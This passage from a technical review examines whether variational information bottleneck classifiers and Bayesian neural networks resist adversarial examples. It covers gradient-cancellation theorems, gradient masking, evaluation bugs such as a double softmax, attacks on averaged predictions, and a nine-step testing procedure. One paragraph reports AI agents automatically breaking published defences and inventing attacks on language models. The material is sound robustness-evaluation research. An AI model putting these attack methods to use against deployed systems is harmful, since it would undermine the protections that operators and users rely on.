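where the average is over weights drawn from q. This closely resembles the VIB loss, except that the KL penalty now applies to the weights instead of an image's code. In the common mean-field version, q gives each weight its own independent normal distribution, so the network has two numbers to learn per weight, a mean and a standard deviation. This costs far less than HMC and works on large networks.

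The independence assumption tends to make q too narrow. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum, so the data determine the sum fairly precisely but hardly constrain the difference. The posterior is then a long diagonal ridge. If the correlation between the weights is −0.99, the best independent approximation gives each weight about one-seventh of its true standard deviation, because a wider approximation would put too much probability off the ridge. The networks drawn from q are therefore more alike than those drawn from the posterior.

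Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs even less computation. It leaves dropout on at test time, so each pass through the network uses a different random subset of units, and the model averages the results. This is a form of variational inference in which randomly dropping units produces the distribution over weights. The extra computation comes mainly from the repeated passes.

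Function-space variational inference, which Rudner and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the functions that networks compute instead of their weights. This is appealing because very different weights can give identical predictions. Feng and colleagues, who include Rudner, consider it the state of the art for estimating uncertainty and have run it on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. But like the other variational methods, it is not guaranteed to reach the true posterior.

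### Why the gradients should cancel

Carbone and colleagues' theorem depends on the geometry of the data. Handwritten digits occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible 784-pixel images. Pixels near the border, for instance, are zero in every digit image. Carbone and colleagues assume that the real data lie on a smooth surface, the data manifold, with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

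A simple case shows the whole argument. Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, but every input in the data has x₂ = 0, so the data manifold is a line. The correct score is x₁, and a positive score means class A. Consider the networks

f(x) = x₁ + w·x₂

All of them are exactly right on the line, whatever the value of w, so the data give no information about w. If the prior was symmetric about zero, the posterior is too.

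The input (0.2, 0) belongs to class A, and an attacker can change x₂ by up to 0.1. Against the network with w = 3, the attacker moves x₂ to −0.1 and the score falls to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which changes the predicted label. Against w = −3, moving x₂ to +0.1 does the same. But the average of the two networks' scores is x₁, so it stays at 0.2 wherever the attacker moves x₂.

Carbone and colleagues extended this reasoning to neural networks in an ideal limit of unlimited width, unlimited data and fully converged training. They relied on earlier results about very wide networks, which imply that such a network reaches zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so its gradient has no component along it. An attack can therefore succeed only by leaving the manifold, and the gradient it follows is perpendicular to the manifold. If the data filled every direction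 around an image, the gradient would be zero and a gradient attack would have no direction to follow.

The data do not fix the network's behaviour in those directions. Suppose a perfectly fitted network has slope v away from the manifold at some image. Adding a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold but has slope −2v at that image produces a network with slope −v. With unlimited width, some weight setting can represent the new function too. Both networks fit the data perfectly, so they have the same likelihood, and a prior that favours neither gives them the same posterior probability. Carbone and colleagues concluded that the gradients cancel on average:

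⟨∇ₓ L(x, w)⟩ = 0

The angle brackets denote an average over the posterior. The paper's version of FGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of this average, which is zero, so the attack has no direction to move in. PGD fails for the same reason.

The last step had a gap because it showed that every network has an opposite, but not that the two kinds are equally probable overall. In the two-coordinate example, if w = 3 had twice the posterior probability of w = −3, the average slope would be 1 instead of zero. In a later paper, the team described the 2020 result as a conjecture about the average.

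Carbone's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Interpretability of Neural Networks' Predictions under Adversarial Attacks*, gives a proof that uses a flat prior over functions. Under this prior, adding a fixed function to every function in a set leaves the set's probability unchanged. Functions with slope v and functions with slope −v differ only by such a shift, so they are equally probable. But Carbone acknowledges that no genuine probability distribution is flat in this sense. If every slope from minus infinity to plus infinity is equally likely, the average slope is undefined unless one treats the flat prior as the limit of ever wider symmetric priors.

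The thesis also explains that the posterior has to stay spread out, because a BNN whose posterior shrank to a single point would behave like one ordinary network and be exactly as vulnerable. In simpler statistical models, the posterior does shrink towards a point as data accumulate. But Carbone plotted HMC samples from MNIST networks and found several separate clusters of weights, which is evidence against this happening there.

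### The proof through Gaussian processes

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) proved the cancellation without a flat prior, using a link between wide BNNs and Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′, so it determines how much an observation at one input affects the prediction at another.

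The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the weights have independent normal priors, these contributions are independent, and their sum approaches a normal distribution as the number of units grows. An infinitely wide BNN is therefore a Gaussian process, and similar results hold for deeper and convolutional networks.

This helps because the average prediction of a Gaussian process has an exact formula. For a regression problem with training inputs X, targets y and noise variance σ²,

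m(x) = K(x, X) (K(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Only K(x, X) depends on the new input x. Everything after it is a fixed list of numbers, so we can call them αₙ and write

m(x) = Σₙ αₙ K(x, xₙ)

If every kernel term has zero slope in some direction, the average prediction does too.

The theorem has two conditions. The data manifold must be a linear subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. The kernel must depend on its inputs through their dot product, as in g(x·x′), or through the distance between them. Let v be a direction at right angles to the subspace. For a dot-product kernel, the key line of the proof is

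v · ∇ₓ g(x·xₙ) = g′(x·xₙ) (v·xₙ) = 0

The last factor is zero because xₙ lies in the subspace and v is perpendicular to it. For a kernel based on squared distance, the corresponding factor is v·(x − xₙ), which is zero because x and xₙ both lie in the subspace, and so does their difference. (The theorem allows powers other than the square, but this step works only for the square.) The kernel of a wide, fully connected network also depends on the length of x, which adds a term proportional to v·x that is also zero.

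In the two-coordinate example, every training input has the form (aₙ, 0), so its dot product with (x₁, x₂) is aₙx₁, which does not depend on x₂.

This result is stronger than the one from 2020, because the gradient away from the subspace cancels for a training set of any size, even if the fit is poor. The gradient along the subspace still vanishes only if the model has low loss there. Classification complicates the formula for the average, which is still a fixed weighted sum of kernel terms, so the key line still applies.

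The newer theorem also concerns the gradient of the network's output, whereas the older one used the gradient of the loss. This avoids the problem that on a perfectly fitted image the loss gradient is already zero for a single network, which leaves averaging nothing to cancel. The gradient is zero there because a smooth loss that cannot fall below zero is at its minimum wherever it equals zero.

Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the slope is zero only on average. Its variance is generally not zero, so individual networks can still be steep. The term v · ∇ₓK(x, xₙ) in the key line is the covariance between the slope at x and the function's value at a training point. In a Gaussian process, zero covariance means independence, so the training data leave the slope's distribution exactly as it was in the prior, and the slope still varies from network to network.

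Real images do not lie on a flat subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds because, for many kernels, only nearby training points have much influence, and a smooth surface is nearly flat over short distances. This is plausible, but they do not prove it or bound the error.

They tested the theory on artificial data along the line x₁ = x₂, where they could directly measure the slope at right angles to it. With HMC and an assumed noise level of 0.4, the average size of that slope was 0.056 for a network with 16 hidden units and 0.013 for one with 512. With ordinary training, the figures were 0.434 and 0.123. Slopes along the line hardly changed with width. Bayesian averaging therefore flattened the function away from the data, although ordinary training also benefited from extra width. The benefit of averaging also depended on the assumed noise level.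 At 0.1, the 512-unit HMC network had a slope of 0.048, less than a threefold improvement over ordinary training.

The freedom that allows the gradients to cancel can also make a BNN less accurate. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) examines the border pixels of MNIST that are zero in every image. In a fully connected network, the data give no information about the first-layer weights attached to these pixels, so their posterior equals their prior, as it does for w in the two-coordinate example. If random noise makes those pixels non-zero, the BNN multiplies the noise by weights drawn from the prior. Its accuracy falls well below that of a single network trained to the posterior's peak, because the single network ignores these pixels. The same problem arises whenever the input features have a fixed linear relationship.

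### Gradients and attacks on trained networks

Carbone and colleagues tested whether real networks came close to the ideal. They trained BNNs with HMC and variational inference on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then measured the average loss gradient for 1,000 test images from each set. Gradients from single sampled networks were far from zero, but the averages shrank as more samples were included and settled close to zero by about 100 samples. They shrank faster with HMC than with variational inference, as expected if a better approximation to the posterior gives better cancellation.

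This fits the theorem but is not very specific to it. Averaging 100 gradients that point in unrelated directions gives a vector about a tenth as long, whatever makes them differ. A small gradient may also be enough for an attacker, since FGSM uses only its sign. Carbone and colleagues made this second point and then tested actual attacks.

They used 500 images and a radius of 0.1, a third of the usual radius for MNIST, and averaged the gradient over 250 posterior samples. PGD had 15 steps and one restart. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The BNNs' accuracy was as follows:

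| Dataset and method | Random changes | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

On MNIST, the HMC network kept 96 per cent accuracy under FGSM and 97 per cent under PGD, about the same as the paper's HMC networks scored on clean images. Random changes did more damage than either attack in three of the four rows of the results table. Carbone and colleagues took this to confirm that the gradients had become useless to an attacker.

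The gradient attacks greatly overestimated robustness. Random changes within the permitted radius cut the HMC network's MNIST accuracy to 85 per cent, so its accuracy under the worst attack could not have been higher than that. An attack that does less damage than random changes is a clear sign of gradient masking. Feng and colleagues, who do not dispute the theorem, later found errors in the attack code, corrected them and broke the models.

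In the 2025 paper, Bortolussi and colleagues report lower figures for newly trained MNIST networks at the same radius, using 50 posterior samples. PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy from 91.4 to 86.4 per cent, the variational network's from 97.4 to 50.8 per cent, and an ordinary network's from 98.4 to 33.4 per cent. The ranking matches the theory, but the variational network's advantage is much smaller than the 2020 results suggested, and the HMC network was seven points less accurate than the ordinary one before any attack. The paper also reports that BNNs resisted one gradient-free attack.

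Carbone also tested whether any average of networks would do as well. On 1,000 MNIST images attacked with PGD, an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks trained from different random starts had 0.3 per cent accuracy, while a BNN trained by variational inference had 89.8 per cent. Carbone concluded that averaging over different random starts and training batches is not enough to make a model robust. Bootstrap ensembles, which train each network on a different resampling of the data, should fail too, because resampling creates variation along the data manifold instead of away from it. However, the same gap in accuracy would appear if the attack simply worked better on ordinary networks than on BNNs.

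Another prediction is that a more accurate BNN should be more robust, because it is closer to the ideal of zero loss. Carbone and colleagues compared more than 1,000 networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, measuring how much FGSM changed each one's predicted probabilities. Among high-performing ordinary networks, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. Among HMC networks the trend was reversed, and wider networks were also more robust. With variational inference, higher accuracy seemed to go with lower robustness, as in ordinary networks. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that variational inference underestimates the spread of the posterior, which would leave too little disagreement between sampled networks for their gradients to cancel. The HMC trend may not reflect real robustness, though, since more accurate networks may also be more confident, and extreme confidence can shrink gradients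 without making a network harder to fool.

Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem is far from practice. It requires the true posterior, and they give no guarantee for approximations that need less computation. It also holds only in a limit that no real network reaches, and they know of no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is. In 2020 they tested only FGSM and PGD, leaving more complex gradient attacks and gradient-free attacks for later work. Neither paper's experiments used CIFAR-10 or a harder dataset, and Carbone concedes in her thesis that accurate BNNs are so difficult to train on complex data that the approach is not yet suitable for large-scale use.

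## The sceptical case: weak attacks make models look robust

Most of the evidence for VIB classifiers and BNNs is that an attack failed more often against them than against an ordinary network. Sceptics reply that this can happen without the model becoming any harder to fool. FGSM and PGD rely on the gradient, so a defence that disturbs the gradient can make them fail even when an attacker could still succeed by searching in some other way. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes real robustness, which moves the decision boundary (where the predicted label changes) further from the image, from gradient masking, which leaves the boundary where it was and turns the gradient away from it.

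### How earlier defences fell

The suspicion comes from a persistent cycle, described in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and the other partly. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

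Two of the broken defences relied on random draws at test time, as VIB classifiers and BNNs usually do. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units, much like Monte Carlo dropout, and its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, fixed a numerical fault, and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0 per cent at a radius of 0.031. The other defence randomly resizes and pads ImageNet photographs. Its inventors reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their best attack and dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

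*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) then set out guidelines for testing defences, and testing improved. Adaptive attacks were almost absent from defence papers in 2017 but nearly universal by 2020. Even so, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences it tested. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

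This record is a good reason to distrust a new claim of robustness, but it does not refute any particular one. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the ideas they attacked may still have merit. Sceptics of VIB and BNNs therefore need to explain how a noisy or averaged model could cause an attack to miss adversarial examples that exist.

### Noise and rough loss surfaces

When a model makes a random draw for each prediction, a gradient computed from one draw does not exactly match the model used for the next. The gradient is a useful direction plus random error, and averaging over n independent draws shrinks the error by a factor of √n. If the error is ten times as large as the useful part, it takes 100 draws to make them equal. Athalye and colleagues reject the idea that this extra computation is itself a form of protection, arguing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one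 does not make a model more robust.

Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker averages. Mixup inference, a defence, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's answers. Its inventors ran PGD several times, averaged the resulting images, and measured about 57 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole averaging procedure at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for the underlying network without the defence.

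Of the thirteen defences, the most similar to VIB is a classifier built on a variational autoencoder. For each possible label, it encodes the image as a mean and a spread, draws ten random codes and scores them. PGD did badly against it, but a few thousand random changes per image brought its MNIST accuracy below 50 per cent. The scores varied so much between draws that the model misclassified 5 to 10 per cent of unaltered images on any given attempt, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the model made a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues then raised the number of draws to 100 and attacked only the part of the score that differed much between labels, which brought accuracy below 5 per cent on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

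An attack can also fail against a model with no randomness if the model's loss surface is flat or jagged. A defence called k-winners-take-all makes the surface jagged. In each layer, it keeps the k largest signals and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which signals it keeps. The loss stays roughly constant over a small region, then jumps. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the next one. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, and reduced the model's accuracy under attack from a claimed 13.1 per cent to zero. A version with adversarial training fell from 50.0 to 0.16 per cent. Korshunova and colleagues found flat, non-smooth surfaces in bottleneck models too.

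Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found another pattern in networks with masked gradients. The loss rises sharply close to the image and then falls again, so FGSM's single large step lands beyond the peak. A CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM at radius 16/255 had 71 per cent accuracy on clean images, 77 per cent under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5 per cent under FGSM at 16/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero at both radii.

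Masking can also be partial. Another network that Gomes tested had 73.5 per cent accuracy under PGD and 39 per cent under AutoAttack. An undefended network has zero accuracy under attack, so this network may have gained some real robustness, but much less than the PGD result suggests.

### Extreme scores and a second softmax

Croce and Hein found that saturated class scores, or logits, can remove the gradient altogether. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence whose highest score was typically near 0 and whose other scores were near −200. The softmax turns a gap of 200 into a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which an ordinary 32-bit number cannot represent. Dividing the scores by a constant helped the attack only a little, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 24 to 18 per cent. The defence classifies an image by finding the class centre nearest to its features, so Tramèr and colleagues had the attack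 move the features directly towards the wrong centres, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5 per cent. CEB also trains an image's code to lie near a centre for its class, so the same approach might work against it.

In a BNN, saturation can look like the cancellation that Carbone and colleagues predicted. The average gradient is zero when the sampled networks' gradients cancel out, but also when the computer has rounded each of them to zero. Feng and colleagues examined the code behind the 2020 experiments and found that large logits had caused numerical overflow, leaving many images with a gradient of zero. They divided the logits by 100 to build the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unaltered networks.

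The same code contained a simpler mistake. A BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax. Standard attack packages expect raw scores and apply a softmax themselves. If the tester passes them probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ for ten classes, with y the correct one, the package computes

loss = −log( e^(p_y) / Σⱼ e^(pⱼ) ) = log( Σⱼ e^(pⱼ) ) − p_y

When the model gives the correct label a probability p_y of 1, the other nine probabilities are 0 and the loss is log(e + 9) − 1 = 1.46. When it gives a wrong label a probability of 1, the loss is log(e + 9) − 0 = 2.46. Every other prediction gives a loss between these values, whereas the proper loss runs from zero to infinity. The second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 23 per cent and each of the nine zeros into 8.5 per cent.

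Feng and colleagues found this double softmax in every earlier BNN evaluation whose code they examined, and argue that it weakens attacks by making the probabilities more uniform. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a smaller loss may not weaken them much by itself. But the second softmax also flattens the loss where the model is confidently wrong, and smaller gradients are more likely to round to zero when the logits are extreme.

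### Attacking the average prediction

Attacking a single sampled network is a weak way to attack a BNN. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the change that fools the network with w = 3 raises the score of the network with w = −3 from 0.2 to 0.5, making that network more confident of the right answer. Feng and colleagues found this kind of attack in the code for a BNN defence by Zhang and colleagues. The code drew one random network for each gradient and used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. Each step therefore pushed pixels to one end of their permitted range, so PGD could not make small adjustments.

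The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which means attacking a random model's average behaviour. If f(x, r) is the model's output for image x and random draw r, then

∇ₓ E[f(x, r)] = E[∇ₓ f(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(x, rᵢ)

The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate it from n draws at each step. The equation applies equally well if f is the loss instead of the output, which leaves the attacker with two possible targets. For M sampled networks that give the true class probabilities p₁ to p_M, they are

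average loss = (1/M) Σₘ (−log pₘ)

loss of the average = −log( (1/M) Σₘ pₘ )

A BNN classifies an image by its average prediction, so the second is the right target. Suppose a BNN has three sampled networks and two classes, and an attacker has to choose between two altered versions of the same image:

| True-class probabilities | Average | Result | Average loss | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
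| 0.001, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.63 | Correct | 2.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | Misclassified | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss chooses the first version, which the BNN still classifies correctly, because one extremely confident mistake raises the average loss a great deal but can lower the average probability by no more than a third. An attacker who maximises the loss of the average probability chooses the second version, which the BNN misclassifies.

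The two targets also push the image in different directions. Let z be a network's log-odds for the true class, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average loss weights the gradient of each network's z by 1 − p. For the first version, the weights are 0.999, 0.05 and 0.05, so most of the weight falls on the network that the attack has already fooled. The loss of the average uses weights proportional to p(1 − p), or 0.001, 0.0475 and 0.0475, which favour the two networks that still get the answer right.

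Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if an attack can maximise it perfectly and still fail. For a BNN, the average of the sampled networks' losses is inconsistent. With two classes, the loss of their average prediction is consistent, because the label flips exactly when the average probability of the true class falls below one half. With ten classes, this loss is also imperfect, since a true-class probability of 0.4 may still be the highest. Attacks that target each wrong label in turn help to address this problem.

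Feng and colleagues found that the attacks in the 2020 experiments had followed the average of the loss gradients, which is the weaker target. The 2020 theorem concerned the same average, so even if those gradients cancelled perfectly, an attack on the average prediction could still succeed. The later theorem by Bortolussi and colleagues avoids this objection because it concerns the gradient of the output.

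### A test procedure for noisy and averaged models

Feng and colleagues end their review with seven recommendations for testing BNNs, and Carlini and colleagues give a longer checklist for defences in general. Combined and put in order, they suggest the following procedure:

1. Measure accuracy and loss on clean images. Freeze the normalisation layers, so that an image's result does not depend on the rest of its batch, but leave dropout and other random parts on. If a ten-class model is nearly certain of the correct label and the loss is about 1.46 instead of zero, the code applies softmax twice.
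2. Fix the randomness, for example by attacking one network from the posterior or the mean code of a VIB classifier. If a single BNN sample survives PGD, the attack is probably faulty. A VIB classifier's mean code might survive because compression has helped, so that result needs the remaining checks.
3. Record the size of the gradient at every step. Zeros point to saturated scores. Rescale the scores or use a loss based on the gap between two of them, then try the resulting images on the original model.
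4. Turn the randomness back on and attack the loss of the average prediction. If using more draws per step lowers accuracy, the earlier figure was partly due to sampling noise. Feng and colleagues used ten draws and saw no need for more.
5. Double the number of steps, try other step sizes and add restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack had not converged.
6. Compare FGSM with PGD. If the single step does more damage, PGD is getting stuck.
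7. Increase the radius. Accuracy should never rise, and should be no better than guessing at an l-infinity radius of 0.5. With no limit on the change, it should reach zero. Any other result means that the attack is missing adversarial examples.
8. Search without gradients, using at least 100,000 random changes per image, a gradient-free attack, and examples transferred from a similar undefended model. If these succeed where PGD fails, the model is masking its gradients.
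9. Run AutoAttack and an attack designed for this particular model. An image counts as lost if any attack succeeds on it.

Better attack settings alone can show that a seemingly robust defence is weak. One of the thirteen defences averaged several networks trained to disagree, and its inventors reported 48.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.01, using ten PGD steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and got 26 per cent. Fifty steps brought accuracy down to 20 per cent, 250 steps to 10 per cent, and three repeats to 7 per cent. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

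The check at radius 0.5 is easy to misread. A paper proposing another ensemble defence plotted accuracy against radius and presented the steep fall as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40 per cent at radius 0.5, which is impossible for a properly attacked model. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to an unstable series of functions at the output. By removing these functions and strengthening the attack, they reduced accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 radius from a reported 57 per cent to below 5.

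Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that existing gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomised models. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50 per cent. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about noisy networks in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They argue that researchers had come to treat five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test, although the signs do not cover every case of masking.

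Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that people could not automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack. AI systems have since begun to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the papers and code for published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. One agent broke 75 per cent of the simplified, exercise-style defences but only 13 per cent of those in real research code; another broke 54 and 21 per cent. These figures date from March 2025, and newer models have long overtaken the ones tested. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have invented attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

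## Does either mechanism limit the worst-case perturbation?

A proof that no change within the radius ε alters the prediction would rule out even attacks that a search might miss. The theory for VIB instead limits the average information in a code, and the theory for BNNs limits the average slope of the prediction. Neither of these is the largest effect that a permitted change can have on a particular image, which is what matters to an attacker.

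### Information has no scale

Suppose a label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two features. One equals 5 times the label and the other equals 0.05 times the label, so each reveals the label exactly. An encoder that passes on only the sign of the first feature keeps one bit of information about the input and one bit about the label, so it scores 1 − β on the bottleneck objective. An encoder that passes on only the sign of the second feature gets the same score. But when the label is +1, lowering each feature by 0.1 changes the second from 0.05 to −0.05, which flips the second encoder's output, while the first feature only falls from 5 to 4.9.

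Mutual information depends on which values occur together, not on how far apart they are, so multiplying a feature by 100 leaves its mutual information with everything else unchanged. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) describes the standard information bottleneck objective as unaffected by such rescaling. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) makes a similar point with pairs of small neural networks that have equal scores on the objective, although one is clearly more robust to small distortions.

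The objective is also an average over the data, so a code that uses 100 nats on one image in a hundred and none on the rest scores the same as one that uses one nat on every image. Even a low penalty on every image allows codes to differ enough for an attack to succeed. If the code is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, images with means of +1.41 and −1.41 each have a penalty of only one nat, but their codes are 2.8 standard deviations apart. A classifier needs some such separation to tell classes apart. Korshunova and colleagues point out that the loss does not penalise wrong answers on perturbed images, so a decision boundary may lie very close to a training image.

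Defenders can object that this example is contrived because its two features predict the label equally well. Fischer argued for CEB on the grounds that fragile features are often less reliable, in which case compression should discard them first. Korshunova and colleagues built a toy problem where this should happen. The label is again +1 or −1. When it is +1, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 10, and x₂ is between 0 and 1 nine times out of ten and between −1 and 0 otherwise. When the label is −1, all the signs are reversed. The sign of x₁ always gives the label, so the ideal code is one bit that ignores x₂.

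The VIB classifier that Korshunova and colleagues trained on this problem did not ignore x₂. Shifting x₂ by 1 against the label caused errors even though x₁ was unchanged. A model could learn to use x₂ with little effect on its ordinary accuracy. For example, a classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + x₂ makes mistakes on only 0.5 per cent of ordinary inputs, because x₂ affects the sign only when x₁ is close to zero. Under the attack, its error rate rises to 6 per cent. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm, the approximations in the VIB loss or the tension between the loss's two terms could be responsible, but they did not isolate a cause.

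They also tried a problem that Tsipras and colleagues had devised, in which x₁ matches the label 95 per cent of the time and each of 100 other features is a normal variable with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can reverse these weak features' correlation with the label by shifting each one by 0.6. Korshunova and colleagues expected compression to favour x₁, the robust feature, but among one-bit codes the ideal objective favours the sign of the sum of the 100 fragile features. That sign is correct 99.9 per cent of the time and conveys 0.99 bits about the label, compared with 0.71 bits for x₁.

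The trained VIB model was nevertheless more robust than a linear classifier on this problem, but only with the noise left on at prediction time. In the MNIST experiments by Alemi and colleagues, by contrast, switching the noise off made no difference. The toy problem is an imperfect test of robustness, because shifting all 100 features by 0.6 can change which label is really more probable.

### Noise and the slope of the encoder

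A better reply for the defenders relies on the encoder's noise. Researchers have developed this argument mostly for the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has the same kind of noisy encoder as VIB but a decoder that reconstructs the image instead of predicting a label. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) argues that noise forces similar images to have similar codes, because the decoder has to work from slightly inaccurate codes. But it concedes that ordinary VAEs remain vulnerable, which suggests that the noise does not make them smooth enough.

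Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, turned this intuition into a bound. They call a VAE robust to a change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a chosen distance r of the original one. To a first approximation, this holds for every change with an l2 size below

R = σ · q / ‖J‖

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation in the code, and ‖J‖ is the overall size of the slopes of the code's means with respect to the pixels. The number q depends on how reliably the VAE reconstructs the unaltered image. If noise alone leaves the reconstruction within r in 84 per cent of cases, q is about 1. With σ = 0.5 and ‖J‖ = 2, the VAE is then robust to changes of size up to about 0.25.

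Unlike mutual information, this bound involves distance in the input, and it shows how compression can help. A β-VAE multiplies the compression penalty by β, as VIB does, and Camuto and colleagues found that a larger β increased the noise and reduced the slopes, both of which raise R. The benefit is limited because too much noise ruins the reconstruction even without an attack. The bound also uses the slope at the original image, so it is exact only while the encoder behaves linearly.

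Researchers disagree about whether a larger β makes a β-VAE robust in practice. Camuto and colleagues report that it does, using attacks that try to damage the reconstruction as much as possible. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, tested models on Fashion-MNIST by altering one image until its code resembled that of another. As β rose, the attacks moved the codes less, but the reconstructions still resembled the attacker's target more than the original image, and the attacker did not need to distort the input any more than before. The codes moved less because compression brings the codes of all images closer together, which leaves an attacker less distance to cover. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, trace the weakness to the VAE objective,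 which does not control the encoder away from the training data. If they are right, adjusting β alone cannot be relied on to fix it.

### Adding sensitivity to the objective

If the bottleneck objective ignores distance, an obvious repair is to add a term that does not. Pensia and colleagues add the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of the code changes as the input changes:

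Φ(Z|X) = E ‖∇ₓ log p(z|x)‖²

Their robust information bottleneck minimises

−I(Z;Y) + γ · I(Z;X) + λ · Φ(Z|X)

where γ and λ set the weights of compression and robustness. For a code that multiplies a single feature by a and adds standard normal noise, Φ is simply a². In the example with features of ±5 and ±0.05, an encoder that wants code means of ±1 has to multiply the first feature by 0.2 or the second by 20. The Fisher information is 0.04 in the first case and 400 in the second, so the new term strongly prefers the robust feature.

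Pensia and colleagues prove that a limit on Φ also limits I(Z;X), so robustness in this sense implies some compression. The two-feature example shows that compression does not imply robustness. They therefore also consider dropping the I(Z;X) term and keeping only the Fisher information.

Their result closest to a guarantee concerns small l2 changes of size ε. A change of this size moves the code distribution by a KL divergence of at most about ½ε²Φ. (They state this as an equality, but Φ adds up the sensitivity in all directions, so it is an upper limit for any one of them.) Now let the margin be the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels, where the probabilities come from the code's noise. The share of images whose label no change of size ε can alter is at least

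(share of images with a margin above √η) − ε²Φ/η

plus an error term that becomes negligible as ε shrinks. If 95 per cent of images have a margin above 0.5, so that η = 0.25, and ε²Φ is 0.01, then at least 0.95 − 0.04 = 91 per cent of images are safe, ignoring the error term.

This links an information penalty to worst-case changes, but the condition is much harder to satisfy at commonly used radii. An l-infinity radius of 0.1 on MNIST allows l2 changes of up to 2.8, so ε² is 7.84 and Φ would have to be about 0.0013 to give the same result. The error term may also no longer be negligible at that distance.

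The error term matters because Fisher information measures sensitivity only at the images in the data. Suppose the code is one random bit whose probability p of being 1 is a logistic function of wx. Pensia and colleagues show that its Fisher information is w²p(1 − p). For the fragile feature at x = 0.05, setting w = 400 makes p(1 − p) about two billionths and the Fisher information about 0.0003. The penalty is then almost zero, but a change of 0.1 in x still flips the bit, because p is nearly constant around each of the two data points and changes sharply between them. The same kind of saturation keeps gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples.

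In their MNIST experiments, Pensia and colleagues found that raising λ increased accuracy under FGSM at a radius of 0.1 but reduced accuracy on clean images. Without the penalty, the simplest model was 14.31 per cent accurate under attack. They tested the MNIST models only with FGSM, so it is unclear from these experiments whether the penalty moved the decision boundary or merely flattened the loss near each image.

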